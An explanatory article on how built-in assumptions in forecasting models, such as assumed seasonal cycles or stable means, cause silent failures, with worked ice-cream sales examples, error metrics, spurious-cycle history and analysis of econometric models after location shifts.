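# How Built-in Assumptions in Forecasting Models Cause Silent Failure

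## What is a built-in assumption in a forecasting model, and when does it fail silently?

A forecasting model estimates future values of a quantity from its past values. Electricity companies use such models to plan generation, shops use them to decide how much to order, and health agencies use them to anticipate demand for hospital beds. Each model has assumptions built in by its design or training before it receives the data, such as that a pattern repeats every year or that a value will return to its usual level after straying from it. Machine-learning researchers call these assumptions inductive biases. A true assumption helps the model forecast better with less data, but a false one can make the forecasts badly wrong while the software runs normally and the numbers look reasonable.

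### A small series and its parts

A time series is a list of measurements in time order. The invented example below shows a small ice-cream maker's quarterly sales, in thousands of litres, with two simple forecasts for the third year.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 27 |
| Year 2 | 24 | 35 | 44 | 30 |
| Year 3 (outcome) | 27 | 38 | 49 | 35 |
| Last-value forecast of year 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
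| Seasonal naive forecast of year 3 | 24 | 35 | 44 | 30 |

The series has a trend, a lasting rise or fall in its level. Average quarterly sales rise from 29.25 in the first year to 33.25 in the second and 37.25 in the third. It also has seasonality, a pattern that repeats with a fixed, known period, here a summer peak every four quarters. The rest is noise. Sales rose by 4 on average between the first two years, but the individual quarters rose by 4, 5, 4 and 3, and nothing in the data explains the differences. The University of New Mexico course slides *Time series decomposition* call rises and falls with no fixed period, such as booms and recessions, "cyclic" rather than seasonal.

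A forecast's horizon is the number of steps ahead it reaches. A forecast of all of year 3 made at the end of year 2 has a horizon of four quarters.

A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and its dependence on the past do not change over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives a strict definition, in which a window of the series has the same joint probability distribution wherever it is placed along the series. Ice-cream sales are not stationary, because the trend shifts their mean permanently and the season shifts it every quarter.

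A random walk is non-stationary in a less obvious way. Each value is the previous value plus unpredictable noise. For example, random steps of +2, −1, +3 and −1 turn a starting value of 100 into the series 100, 102, 101, 104, 103. According to Duke University's *Data concepts*, a series is a random walk if the changes between consecutive values are stationary and completely random. A random walk has no level to return to, and it drifts in one direction for long stretches by chance. The textbook chapter *Stationarity and differencing* lists these apparent trends among its typical features.

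### Two naive forecasts and three scores

The last-value forecast, also called the naive forecast, sets every future value equal to the latest one. At the end of year 2, it gives 30 for each quarter of year 3. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last full cycle, so it gives 24, 35, 44 and 30.

The last-value and seasonal naive forecasts are both serious competitors to more elaborate methods. For a random walk whose noise averages zero, the last-value forecast is theoretically the best, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a more elaborate method can beat it only by luck. They say stock prices and wind speeds come close to this case. For data with a clear seasonal pattern, they recommend the seasonal naive forecast as the minimum benchmark.

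Mean squared error is the average of the squared misses. For year 3, it is (3² + 3² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 17 for the seasonal naive forecast and (3² + 8² + 19² + 5²) / 4 = 114.75 for the last-value forecast. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the summer miss of 19 contributes 361 of the last-value forecast's total of 459.

This score depends on the units of the data, so it cannot compare a forecast in litres of ice cream with one in megawatts. Percentage errors can, but they become infinite or undefined when the series contains zeros. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, therefore proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the average size of the forecast's misses by the average size of a naive forecast's misses on the past data. Over years 1 and 2, the last-value forecast, applied one quarter ahead, missed by an average of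 (10 + 10 + 13 + 3 + 11 + 9 + 14) / 7 = 10. The seasonal naive forecast missed year 3 by 4 on average, so its MASE is 4 / 10 = 0.4. A value of 2 would mean misses twice as large as the naive ones. For seasonal data, one can also scale by the past misses of the seasonal naive forecast, which average 4 here. The same forecast then scores 4 / 4 = 1, so a reader needs to know which naive forecast is in the denominator.

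Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's ranges, or prediction intervals. Forecasters compare it with the share they promised. Suppose the ice-cream maker sets each interval at 4 above and below the seasonal naive forecast and promises that 90% of outcomes will fall inside. The outcomes 27 and 38 fall inside, but 49 and 35 fall outside, so coverage is 2 / 4 = 50%. Four outcomes are too few to justify rejecting the method, but a gap that large over forty outcomes would be enough.

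All four misses of the seasonal naive forecast are too low, because it repeats last year's values and so assumes no growth. The three scores don't show this, because each would be the same if two of the misses had been too high and two too low.

### Why every forecaster needs an assumption

A forecasting model must assume something, because past data alone cannot determine a forecast. Suppose quarterly sales can be any whole number from 0 to 99. After eight known quarters, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible versions of year 3, and all of them fit the known data perfectly. Each possible value for that year's first quarter occurs in exactly one million of them, so the past figures alone give no reason to expect 27 rather than 91.

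*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general result. In its example, an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and an observer learns that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. Yet about 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, including a cubic (in arithmetic that wraps around at 19) that takes 0 to 9. Restricting the search to a small family of functions does not determine which guess is right. There are 361 straight lines in this setting, and the paper gives an equally small family that contains the cubic. A small family reduces the risk of fitting noise, but it helps only if some member is close to the true function.

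Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier series cannot tell forecasters what to expect of the next, because the same count applies to whole problems: however many a learner has seen, every possible next one remains open. The argument is logically sound but matters less in practice, because it gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including those where ice cream sells best in a different random month each year. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, observed that results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, still allow one method to beat another on a particular range of problems. A forecaster must therefore make an assumption, and its value depends on where the forecaster applies it.

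A correct assumption reduces the amount of data a model needs. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) uses the simplest case, a straight-line relation, which two points are enough to determine. If the relation is actually y = x², adding more points won't make a straight line correct. The line through (1, 1) and (2, 4) fits both points exactly but gives 28 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the effect of building a repeating pattern into a model. Small neural networks had to label points on a ring, where the correct label alternated in a pattern that repeated up to twelve times around the circle. One network had the true period built in, because it averaged its output over copies of each point rotated by that period. A second network used rotations of 0.7 times the true period. Theory predicts that the first network should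 need fewer examples in proportion to the number of repetitions. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but the wider of Adly's two uncertainty ranges includes the possibility of no such gain. The clearer result is that the second network, whose constraint was equally strong but wrong, did worse than a network with no built-in period. This was one exploratory experiment on artificial data, but it suggests that the benefit of a constraint depends on whether it is correct, not just on how strong it is.

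### Where the assumption sits

An assumption is easiest to find when someone has written it into a formula. For example, a model may forecast sales as a level plus a seasonal term, with one fixed number for each quarter. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it will produce a yearly cycle forever. *Time series components*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, recommends letting percentage growth taper off, since a steady 10% a year implies growth without limit. A model builder who follows that advice builds in the assumption that growth fades.

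Other assumptions follow from a model's architecture, the way it carries out its computation, and do not appear as terms in its formula. A recurrent neural network reads a series one value at a time and updates a running summary, its state, at each step. Many such networks keep the state between −1 and 1. If the forecast is 50 times the state, it can never exceed 50, so the network cannot forecast the ice-cream maker's next summer peak, due at about 53. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) identifies a further assumption in these networks: they apply the same update rule at every step, which suits a process whose rules stay the same over time. A regression tree forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so one trained on years 1 and 2 could not forecast anything above 44.

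Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the effect with machine-learning models that predict each value from a fixed number of earlier ones. On a series that kept rising, the models could barely forecast values beyond the range of their training data. Giving them the changes between values instead of the values themselves is a standard remedy, but a user has to know about the limit to apply it.

The last source of built-in assumptions is training. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, showed that a learner can acquire a useful bias from many related tasks without an expert supplying it. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment as the old ones. This limit matters for pretrained forecasting models, which are large networks trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training.

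The training objective, the quantity that training minimises, also biases a model's forecasts. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, gave several pretrained models a series that jumped at random between 0 and 1. TimesFM, trained to minimise squared error, moved its forecast towards the average, a value the series never took. Chronos, trained to assign probabilities to separate values, settled on 0 or 1. TimesFM moved towards the average because squared error is smallest on average when the forecast equals the mean, not because a designer specified that behaviour.

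### Loud and silent failure

Statisticians call a model misspecified when the patterns it can represent do not match the process that generates the data. Nearly every model is misspecified to some degree, and often this hardly matters. It becomes a problem when the mismatch is large and nobody can detect it.

A loud failure announces itself. The program stops with an error message, or it forecasts sales of minus three thousand litres, and somebody repairs it. A silent failure is a model that is badly wrong while three conditions hold together:

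1. The model raises no error.
2. It passes the checks in routine use.
3. Its output looks plausible.

A false assumption meets the first condition almost automatically, because the software still computes exactly what the formula prescribes. The second depends on the people around the model as much as on the model. A firm that compares every forecast with the last-value forecast may notice a failure within weeks, while another firm with the same software may miss it for years. Plausibility is a poor guide to accuracy. The best forecast of a random walk from a fixed starting point is a flat line, and a forecast with lifelike peaks and dips looks better but is less accurate. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake the flat line for a defect.

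Some evidence shows how often AI systems fail silently, though it is not specific to forecasting. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. The true share could well be higher, since the list excludes failures that nobody has found. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of failures in a working system of language-model agents. Thousands of automated tests and hundreds of further checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output. Errors in a forecast are harder to notice this way, because a sales forecast of 44 looks as plausible as one of 49, while a careful reader may notice a paragraph about a crisis that never happened.

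### False from the start, or false later

Gordon and desJardins call a bias correct if the set of rules it allows includes the true one. In their example, a learner must work out which toy blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. If it considers only size and colour, it concludes that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. This rule fits both observations, but the true rule depends on shape, so the learner could not have found it. The error appears only when the learner encounters a small blue sphere. A seasonal term fitted to data without a season is likewise wrong from the start, and it produces forecasts with peaks that have no cause.

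An assumption can also be true for years and then become false. If a competitor opens next door and takes 15 thousand litres of sales each quarter, the sales series has a location shift, a sudden and lasting change in the level it fluctuates around. A model that assumes sales will return to their old level will keep forecasting a recovery.

An assumption that was false from the start can leave traces in past data, such as a long run of forecasts that miss in the same direction, and a thorough enough test may find them before anyone relies on the model. If the assumption becomes false later, there is no such trace beforehand, and the model's record may be spotless until the break. Only later outcomes, or outside knowledge about the competitor, can then expose the problem.

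Users can find it hard to tell whether an assumption has stopped being true or was never true. Suppose an analyst fits a trend to a random walk that happened to climb for two years. When the climb ends, the analyst will probably conclude that the market has changed and look for the reason. But nothing has changed, because the series never had a trend, and eight quarters of data were too few to show that.

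## What does a model that assumes a repeating cycle predict when there is none?

A model with a built-in cycle forecasts a cycle whatever the data look like, and takes the cycle's shape from past data. If the data contain no cycle, the forecast repeats past noise or part of a past trend as if it were a recurring pattern. The size of the error depends on how the designer built the cycle into the model and on how the data behave.

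### Ways to build in a cycle

The simplest case is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last full cycle of length m. A common refinement averages several past cycles to reduce noise.

Fourier terms also represent a repeating cycle, using sine and cosine waves whose periods are m, m/2, m/3 and so on. Fitting the model to past data sets the height and timing of each wave, and a few waves are enough to produce a smooth yearly pattern. Each wave repeats after m steps, so their sum does too. A model with yearly Fourier terms therefore forecasts the same seasonal shape for every future year.

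Folding arranges the series in a table with one row per cycle and one column per position in the cycle, or phase. For example, 720 hourly readings become 30 rows, one per day, and 24 columns, one per hour. The model forecasts each column from its own past values and uses the same weights for all 24 columns. An ordinary linear model that forecasts 96 hours from the last 720 has a weight for every pair of past and future hours, or 96 × 720 = 69,120 weights. The folded model forecasts 4 days from the last 30, so it needs only 4 × 30 = 120. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) show in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* that folding by a period w divides the number of weights by w². But in its simplest form, the folded model forecasts 9 a.m. tomorrow from earlier readings at 9 a.m. and makes almost no use of the reading from an hour ago.

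All of these methods need a period, and many recent models find it with a fast Fourier transform, or FFT. The FFT rewrites a window of data as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles within the window, and the model uses the period of the strongest wave. This works on the eight quarters of ice-cream sales in the previous section, where the four-quarter wave has a strength of 41 and no other wave exceeds 11.

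However, the FFT describes every series as a sum of waves, and unless the series is constant, one of them is the strongest. On a straight line that rises for 96 hours, the strongest wave has a period of 96 hours, followed by a 48-hour wave half as strong and a 32-hour wave a third as strong. These "periods" are fractions of the window length, so a longer window would give longer ones. Pure noise also has a strongest wave. In a window of 96 random values, the strongest wave has on average more than four times the power (squared strength) of a typical wave.

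*DropoutTS* (2026) explains that the FFT treats the window as one period of an endlessly repeating sequence, so a rising series seems to fall abruptly from its last value back to its first. Reproducing that jump takes waves of many frequencies, none of which exists in the data. *DropoutTS* therefore subtracts a straight line from the series before applying the FFT.

Models differ in how strictly they screen the periods found by the FFT. *PHAT* (2026) applies the FFT to each variable, groups the variables by dominant period and folds each group at that period. *KALEIDO* (2026) is stricter and accepts a period only if the peak stands out from the rest of the spectrum, the training data cover at least three cycles, and the series correlates with a copy of itself shifted by one period. If no candidate passes, though, *KALEIDO* folds the series at the standard calendar period for its sampling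 frequency, so it assumes a cycle even when it has detected none.

A wrong period sometimes does little damage. In the *LightGTS* (2025) experiments, the FFT found the right period for solar power, electricity use and road traffic, but sometimes missed it in weather and transformer data, where the pattern is weaker. These misses could reduce accuracy, although the model still beat the best competing methods. On exchange rates, the choice of period hardly mattered. A likely reason is that *LightGTS* cuts the series into whole cycles and passes all of them to the network, so the latest value stays available wherever the cuts fall.

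### The cost of using old values

Suppose a monthly series rises by b every month, with no noise or cycle. A forecast that copies a value from k months before its target is too low by b × k. A seasonal naive forecast that assumes a cycle of m months copies values m months older than their targets throughout the first cycle, so its error is b × m every month. In the second cycle it copies the same values again, now 2m months older than their targets, and the error doubles to 2 × b × m. The last-value forecast for h months ahead uses a value h months older than its target, so its error is b × h. The two forecasts tie in the last month of each cycle, and the last-value forecast is better in every other month.

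The same arithmetic applies to the variances of a random walk. Two values k steps apart differ by the sum of k independent noise terms, so their difference has a variance of k times the noise variance. At h steps ahead, within the first cycle of length m, the error variance is therefore m times the noise variance for the seasonal naive forecast and h times for the last-value forecast. For m = 12, the error variance over the first year averages 12 times the noise variance for the seasonal naive forecast and (1 + 2 + … + 12) / 12 = 6.5 times for the last-value forecast.

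The table gives yearly averages for m = 12, with errors on the line in multiples of the slope b and error variances on the random walk in multiples of the noise variance.

| Forecast | Line, year 1 | Line, year 2 | Random walk, year 1 | Random walk, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 6.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Repeat the last cycle | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Repeat the average of the last five cycles | 36 | 48 | 26.4 | 38.4 |

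The bottom row shows that a forecaster who blames the misses on noise and averages over more history can make them larger. If a series really consists of a fixed yearly pattern plus independent noise, averaging five cycles instead of copying one reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2 times the noise variance. But on the rising line, the same averaging triples the first-year error, because the values it uses are on average 36 months older than their targets. On the random walk, it more than doubles the error variance.

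The relative increase in error also shrinks as the horizon grows. On the random walk, repeating the last cycle adds an average of 5.5 noise variances to the squared error however many full cycles the forecast covers, while the unavoidable error keeps growing. Its average squared error exceeds that of the last-value forecast by 85% over one year, 44% over two years and 9% over ten. A test that reports only long horizons can therefore make a false cycle look almost harmless.

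### Cycles that come from noise

People build cycles into models of data that have none partly because random series can look cyclical. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutzky demonstrated this in 1927 with numbers from a government lottery. He took the last digit of each number and added up every run of ten consecutive digits (Slutzky, 1937, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*). Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the new series rises and falls gradually, in waves. One stretch of it closely resembled an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877.

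Summing the sums gave a smoother series, whose waves could be mistaken for regular ones. After Slutzky removed five slower waves from a stretch of 240 values, a single sine wave tracked the remainder for six full periods. The pattern had no cause that could sustain it, though many analysts would accept six periods as proof of a cycle. Slutzky concluded that after some number of periods "every regime becomes disarranged" and another replaces it.

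Such waves are useless for forecasting more than a few steps ahead. In the series of ten-digit sums, values ten or more steps apart are sums of separate digits, so they are independent. If an analyst sees a 20-step cycle and forecasts by repeating it, each error is the difference between two independent values, which has twice the variance of the series. Forecasting the long-run average every time would halve the mean squared error.

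*The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) describes two readings of the experiment. The first is that the match with the English economy is a statistical illusion. The second, which attracted Western economists, is that real booms and recessions arise similarly, from the accumulated effects of random events such as inventions and storms. The choice between them matters for economic theory but much less for forecasting, because neither reading implies that the next recession will arrive on schedule.

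Analysts often fit a straight line to a series, subtract it and study what is left, but doing this to a random walk can create a false cycle. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) shows that the remainder looks strongly periodic, with a dominant period 0.83 times the length of the sample. Ten years of monthly data would show a cycle of about 100 months, and twenty years would show one of about 199 months, whereas the length of a real cycle would not depend on the length of the sample.

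This happens because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder that averages zero and has no overall slope, so it must cross zero at least twice. A random walk drifts slowly, so the remainder tends to form roughly one large wave across the sample. Pollock adds in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics* that a longer stretch of random walk looks just like a shorter one after rescaling, so the wave lengthens with the sample. Subtracting a line, as *DropoutTS* does before its FFT, therefore suits a straight trend with stationary noise around it, but on a random walk it replaces one false cycle with another.

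Data processing misled the prominent economist Simon Kuznets, who reported swings in economic growth lasting about 20 years. He had smoothed annual data with a five-year average and then taken differences between values ten years apart. In 1968, the economist E. P. Howrey identified this processing as the source of the swings. Pollock calculates that the two operations together amplify 20-year waves more than threefold.

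Pollock nevertheless objects to dismissing every business cycle this way. Nelson and Kang's result concerns random walks, and in Pollock's view a real economy is not one, because it rebounds alternately from limits on capacity and floors on demand. This is a fair restriction on what their result proves, but it gives little support to a model with a fixed period, since an economy need not reach those limits every 100 months.

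### A slow wave or a lasting rise

A trend can also look like part of a wave too slow to complete a cycle within the data. Lange, Brunton and Kutz (2020) acknowledge and discuss this problem in *From Fourier to Koopman*, which presents two wave-based methods for long-range forecasting. They begin with a defect of the FFT. Every wave it uses completes a whole number of cycles within the data window, so the sum of these waves can fit the past perfectly, but its forecast repeats the window from the beginning.

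Their methods use the FFT only for a first guess at each frequency, then adjust the frequencies to fit the data better. The waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles in the window, and their periods need not have a common multiple. Such series are called quasi-periodic. Electricity demand in part of the German grid, for example, has daily, weekly and yearly patterns. In forecasts of that demand, the better of the two methods had a relative error of 0.19 over the whole test period, against 0.45 for an LSTM, a widely used recurrent neural network.

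The adjusted model still consists entirely of waves that neither grow nor fade, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that data alone usually cannot show whether a slow increase is a trend or part of a slow wave. For example, a wave with a period of 1,000 days departs from a straight line by less than 2% over 100 days of observations centered on its midpoint, where it climbs fastest. But the wave will peak 200 days after the observations end and return to its midpoint after 450 days, while a line would keep rising.

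Lange and colleagues compared their simpler wave method with dynamic mode decomposition, which can represent growth and decay as well as oscillation. On three fluid flows, the wave method had errors below 2%, while dynamic mode decomposition had errors between about 4% and 175%. On a video of a fan, the wave method did worse. Its error was 12.3% against 7% a quarter of the way through the test, and 27.3% against 22% by the end. They attribute this to a component of the video that increased over time instead of oscillating.

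They list the strong built-in assumption as both a disadvantage and an advantage. The methods "will not work well" on data from systems that are not quasi-periodic, but their forecasts can never grow without bound. This guarantee prevents one obvious kind of failure, but it also makes silent failure easier to miss. When a series has a lasting rise, the forecast eventually turns back towards familiar values, which may well reassure an experienced user.

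### The same folding on transformer readings and exchange rates

The clearest recent comparison of a true and a false cycle is the November 2026 audit by Ait Yahia and colleagues. They fitted folded and full linear models by least squares, using the same procedure for both, and trained no neural networks, so differences in training techniques cannot explain the results. Each model used 720 past values to forecast the next 96 or 720.

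The table shows mean squared errors for three of the eight datasets, with the data scaled to a common spread. ETTh1 contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer and has a clear daily pattern. Weather contains measurements taken every ten minutes. Exchange contains the daily exchange rates of eight currencies and has no stable period.

| Data and horizon | Simple baseline | Folded model | Full linear model |
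|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.512 (repeat last day) | 0.371 | 0.373 |
| ETTh1, 720 steps | 0.655 (repeat last day) | 0.426 | 0.434 |
| Weather, 96 steps | 0.317 (repeat last day) | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Exchange, 96 steps | 0.081 (last value) | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Exchange, 720 steps | 0.810 (last value) | 0.968 | 0.916 |

The audit labels the whole baseline column "seasonal naive", but the figures for exchange rates come from the last-value forecast. A reader who relied on the label would conclude that repeating a cycle worked best on exchange rates, which is the opposite of the finding.

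On ETTh1, the folded model has 120 weights and is slightly more accurate at forecasting 96 steps ahead than a full model with 69,120. Both are far more accurate than repeating the last day. The data has a real daily pattern, so the 24 hours can share weights without losing accuracy.

Ait Yahia and colleagues folded exchange-rate data every 24 days, although the series has no 24-day cycle. At 96 steps ahead, the folded model's error is 25% higher than the full model's and 30% higher than that of the last-value forecast, which simply repeats the most recent value. At 720 steps, it is 6% and 20% higher. The full model also has a higher error than the last-value forecast, so folding explains only part of the shortfall.

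A folded model cannot copy the latest value to every future date, because that value belongs to only one of its 24 columns. On a random walk, the best it can do is very nearly to repeat the last 24 values, which would raise the error above that of the last-value forecast by 24% at 96 steps and by 3% at 720. The observed gaps between the folded and full models are similar, at 25% and 6%. Exchange rates are only roughly a random walk, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the folded model's extra error comes mainly from its limited access to recent values.

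The folded model also did worse than the full model on Weather. For the 96-step (16-hour) forecast, the folded model in the table used a period of 48 steps (8 hours), and its error was 27% higher. Ten-minute readings change smoothly, so the latest one predicts the next hour or two better than a reading from several hours earlier. When Ait Yahia and colleagues folded at two steps, which keeps a very recent value in every column, the error was within 0.5% of the full model's. Weather does have a daily cycle, but folding at a full day for the 720-step forecast still raised the error by about 9%. Building in a real cycle can therefore make forecasts worse if it displaces better information.

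Readers could not have detected the false cycle from the errors alone. The folded model's error is lower on exchange rates, where it fails (0.105), than on ETTh1, where it succeeds (0.371), and the failure becomes apparent only in comparison with the baseline. According to the audit, papers on these benchmarks almost never report the seasonal naive forecast.

*FreDo* (Sun and Boning, 2022) proposed a baseline called AverageTile, which averages the past cycles in its input and repeats the result. On electricity use at 720 steps, its error was 0.267, the same as that of Autoformer, a much larger neural network also designed around periodic patterns. Sun and Boning saw no clear period in exchange rates, so they turned off the assumption of a repeating cycle by setting the cycle length to 1 by hand. With a single past value as input, AverageTile then becomes the last-value forecast. Its errors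 on exchange rates were 0.081 and 0.810, the same as in the audit four years later, while Autoformer's were 0.085 and 1.012.

One of their results limits what can be concluded from the benchmark. FreDo, a trained network that refines AverageTile's forecast, had an error of 0.490 on exchange rates at 720 steps, far below the last-value forecast's 0.810. Its only input in that experiment was the latest rate, so it cannot have found a cycle in the recent data. It must have learned from the training years how rates at a given level tend to move afterwards. The last-value forecast was therefore beatable on this stretch of history, even though none of the audit's linear models beat it. But the test data cover only about 1,500 days, enough for just two separate 720-day forecasts, so one long currency movement could decide the ranking. The 96-step comparison is better evidence because it covers about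 fifteen separate periods. FreDo's error there was 0.078, barely below the last-value forecast's.

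## What does a model that assumes stability predict when the data trend or shift?

A model that assumes stability forecasts a return to a fixed level or a fixed rate of growth. If the series has moved permanently to a new level, each new forecast heads back towards the old one until somebody changes the model. If the series keeps rising, the errors also grow from one forecast date to the next. Some recent neural networks have a related assumption in the matrix that moves their forecasts forward in time.

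### Returning to a level that has moved

The simplest model with a level to return to is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

y(t) = μ + φ × (y(t−1) − μ) + noise

Here μ is the mean, and φ is a number between −1 and 1 that sets how much of a departure from the mean carries over to the next step. If φ is 0.8 and the latest value is 10 above the mean, the model forecasts 8 above the mean one step ahead and 6.4 above it two steps ahead. The forecast for h steps ahead is μ + φʰ × (latest value − μ), which approaches μ as h grows.

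Suppose μ is 100 and φ is 0.8, and then a location shift of δ = 10 raises the mean to 110. Once the series has settled there, its expected value is 110 at every horizon. A model with the old mean forecasts 100 + 0.8ʰ × 10, so on average it is too low by

δ × (1 − φʰ)

This is 2.0 at one step, 6.7 at five and 8.9 at ten, and it approaches the full 10 at long horizons.

This formula holds even before the series has settled around its new mean. From a latest value y, the true expected outcome is μ + δ + φʰ × (y − μ − δ), and the forecast is μ + φʰ × (y − μ). Subtracting the forecast from the expected outcome removes y and leaves δ × (1 − φʰ), so the average error is the same at every forecast date after the shift, as long as the model keeps its old mean. The table gives the forecast and the expected outcome for three dates.

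| Forecast date | Latest value | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the shift | 100 | 100.0 / 102.0 | 100.0 / 106.7 | 100.0 / 108.9 |
| One step later | 102 | 101.6 / 103.6 | 100.7 / 107.4 | 100.2 / 109.1 |
| After settling | 110 | 108.0 / 110.0 | 103.3 / 110.0 | 101.1 / 110.0 |
| Average error at every date | | 2.0 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

No method can avoid the error caused by an unexpected shift after the forecast is made, but methods differ in how accurate they are afterwards. Once the series has settled, the last-value forecast is right on average, although every forecast includes the noise in the latest value.

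Whether that noise is worth accepting depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 3, which gives the series a standard deviation of 5 around its mean. Without a shift, the mean squared error at ten steps is 24.7 for the AR(1) forecast and 44.6 for the last-value forecast. After the shift of 10, the AR(1) error rises to 104.4, while the last-value error is unchanged. The two methods tie at every horizon when the shift equals one standard deviation of the series, here 5, so assuming a stable mean improves the forecast only when shifts are smaller than that.

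Re-estimating the model reduces the forecast error but produces misleading parameters. Suppose half of a very long record comes before the shift and half after. The fitted mean is then 105, a level around which the series has never settled. The fitted φ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, because values on either side of the shift stay far from 105 for long periods, which looks like a slow return to the mean. The average error at ten steps falls from 8.9 to 3.3. A larger shift would push the fitted φ closer to 1, where the forecast is the last observed value.

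A lasting trend does more damage than a single shift. If a series rises by b at each step and now stands d above the model's mean, the forecast for h steps ahead is too low by b × h + d × (1 − φʰ). With b = 1, d = 10 and φ = 0.8, the errors are 3.0 at one step ahead and 18.9 at ten. Ten steps later, d has grown to 20, and the errors are 5.0 and 27.9. On both dates, the last-value forecast is too low by 1 at one step ahead and by 10 at ten.

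Models with a built-in trend have a similar problem when the slope of that trend changes. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, describe successive one-step errors that have the same sign and grow as the forecast date advances. Official forecasts of UK productivity were also wrong in the same direction for years.

### Equilibrium correction in economics

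Economists often forecast several series that drift separately but stay close to one another over the long run. Money holdings and spending are one example. Both may wander like random walks, while the ratio between them keeps returning to a usual value. Such series are called cointegrated. An equilibrium-correction model uses the relation to forecast growth:

growth = γ + α × (last period's gap − μ) + noise

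The gap measures how far apart the series are, μ is its usual size, γ is average growth, and α is the share of any excess gap that the series corrects each period. In the simplest case α is negative, so an unusually large gap lowers the growth forecast. The AR(1) above has this form, with γ = 0 and α = φ − 1 = −0.2.

Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, places most econometric models in this class, including almost all regressions and many models of volatility. He reports that after a shift in the equilibrium, their forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. In the middle row of the table, the series is at 102 and rising toward 110. The model still assumes a return to the old mean of 100, so it forecasts a fall to 101.6, when the expected next value is 103.6. This happens whenever the series is between its old equilibrium and its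 new one. Once the series has settled at the new equilibrium, it stays level on average, but the model continues to forecast a fall.

Hendry illustrates how large the error can be with round figures based on UK money demand. In the example, people correct a tenth of any excess each period, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5%, and the equilibrium shifts by half of the money stock. The first forecast after the shift misses by 5%, more than three standard deviations. The error in the forecast level then grows with the horizon towards 50%, or 33 standard deviations.

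Unlike errors in the level, errors in forecast growth shrink with the horizon, because the series moves less at each step as it nears its new level. In the AR(1) example, the average error in the forecast change is 2.0 for the first step, 0.8 for the fifth and 0.3 for the tenth, while the error in the level climbs to 8.9. Someone who judges the model only by its long-range growth forecasts could conclude that it works well.

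A model that was correct before a shift can still give biased forecasts after it. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) derives the bias for a forecaster who knows the exact process and all its coefficients up to the forecast date. A new one-step forecast made one period after the shift has the same average error as the one made just before it. A sound causal theory does not prevent this error if it contains the old equilibrium.

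Shifts in the equilibrium matter more than shifts in average growth mainly because they can be much larger. Hendry calculates that even a dramatic doubling of economic growth, from 2.5% to 5% a year, would change quarterly growth by only 0.4 standard deviations of typical noise. An equilibrium relation, such as the one between consumption and income, could plausibly shift by three to ten standard deviations.

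Updating the coefficients of such a model has the same side effect as in the AR(1) example. Hendry notes that updating would drive the estimate of α to zero, which removes the equilibrium and leaves a model of changes. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, also warn that updating after an equilibrium shift can lose the long-run relation. But they find that updating can help when the break lies outside the model and changes how the explanatory variables move together. Forecasters can also difference the model or add a correction to its intercept, but either change makes the forecasts noisier.

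### Why a wrong model need not fail systematically

If the data are stationary, a misspecified model can forecast about as well as it did in the past. Suppose a forecaster uses the right mean of 100 in the AR(1) example but sets φ to 0.5 instead of 0.8. The one-step forecast is 1.5 too low when the series is 5 above its mean and 1.5 too high when it is 5 below, so these errors cancel over time. The mean squared error is 11.25, compared with 9 for the correct φ, but it was also 11.25 in the past, so the forecaster knows what accuracy to expect.

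Leaving out a relevant variable has much the same effect. If an ice-cream maker's model ignores temperature, its fitted average still includes the effect of typical weather, so its forecasts tend to be too low in unusually hot quarters and too high in unusually cool ones. These errors make the forecasts less accurate but don't bias them. If summers become permanently warmer, however, the forecasts become biased and tend to be too low.

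Clements and Hendry sort the sources of forecast error by whether the errors they cause average zero. The wrong number of lags, imprecise coefficients and ordinary noise mainly widen the spread of the errors. Unmodelled changes in a mean or a trend, called location shifts, push the errors in one direction, so Clements and Hendry attribute most systematic failures to these shifts and give misspecification a much smaller role.

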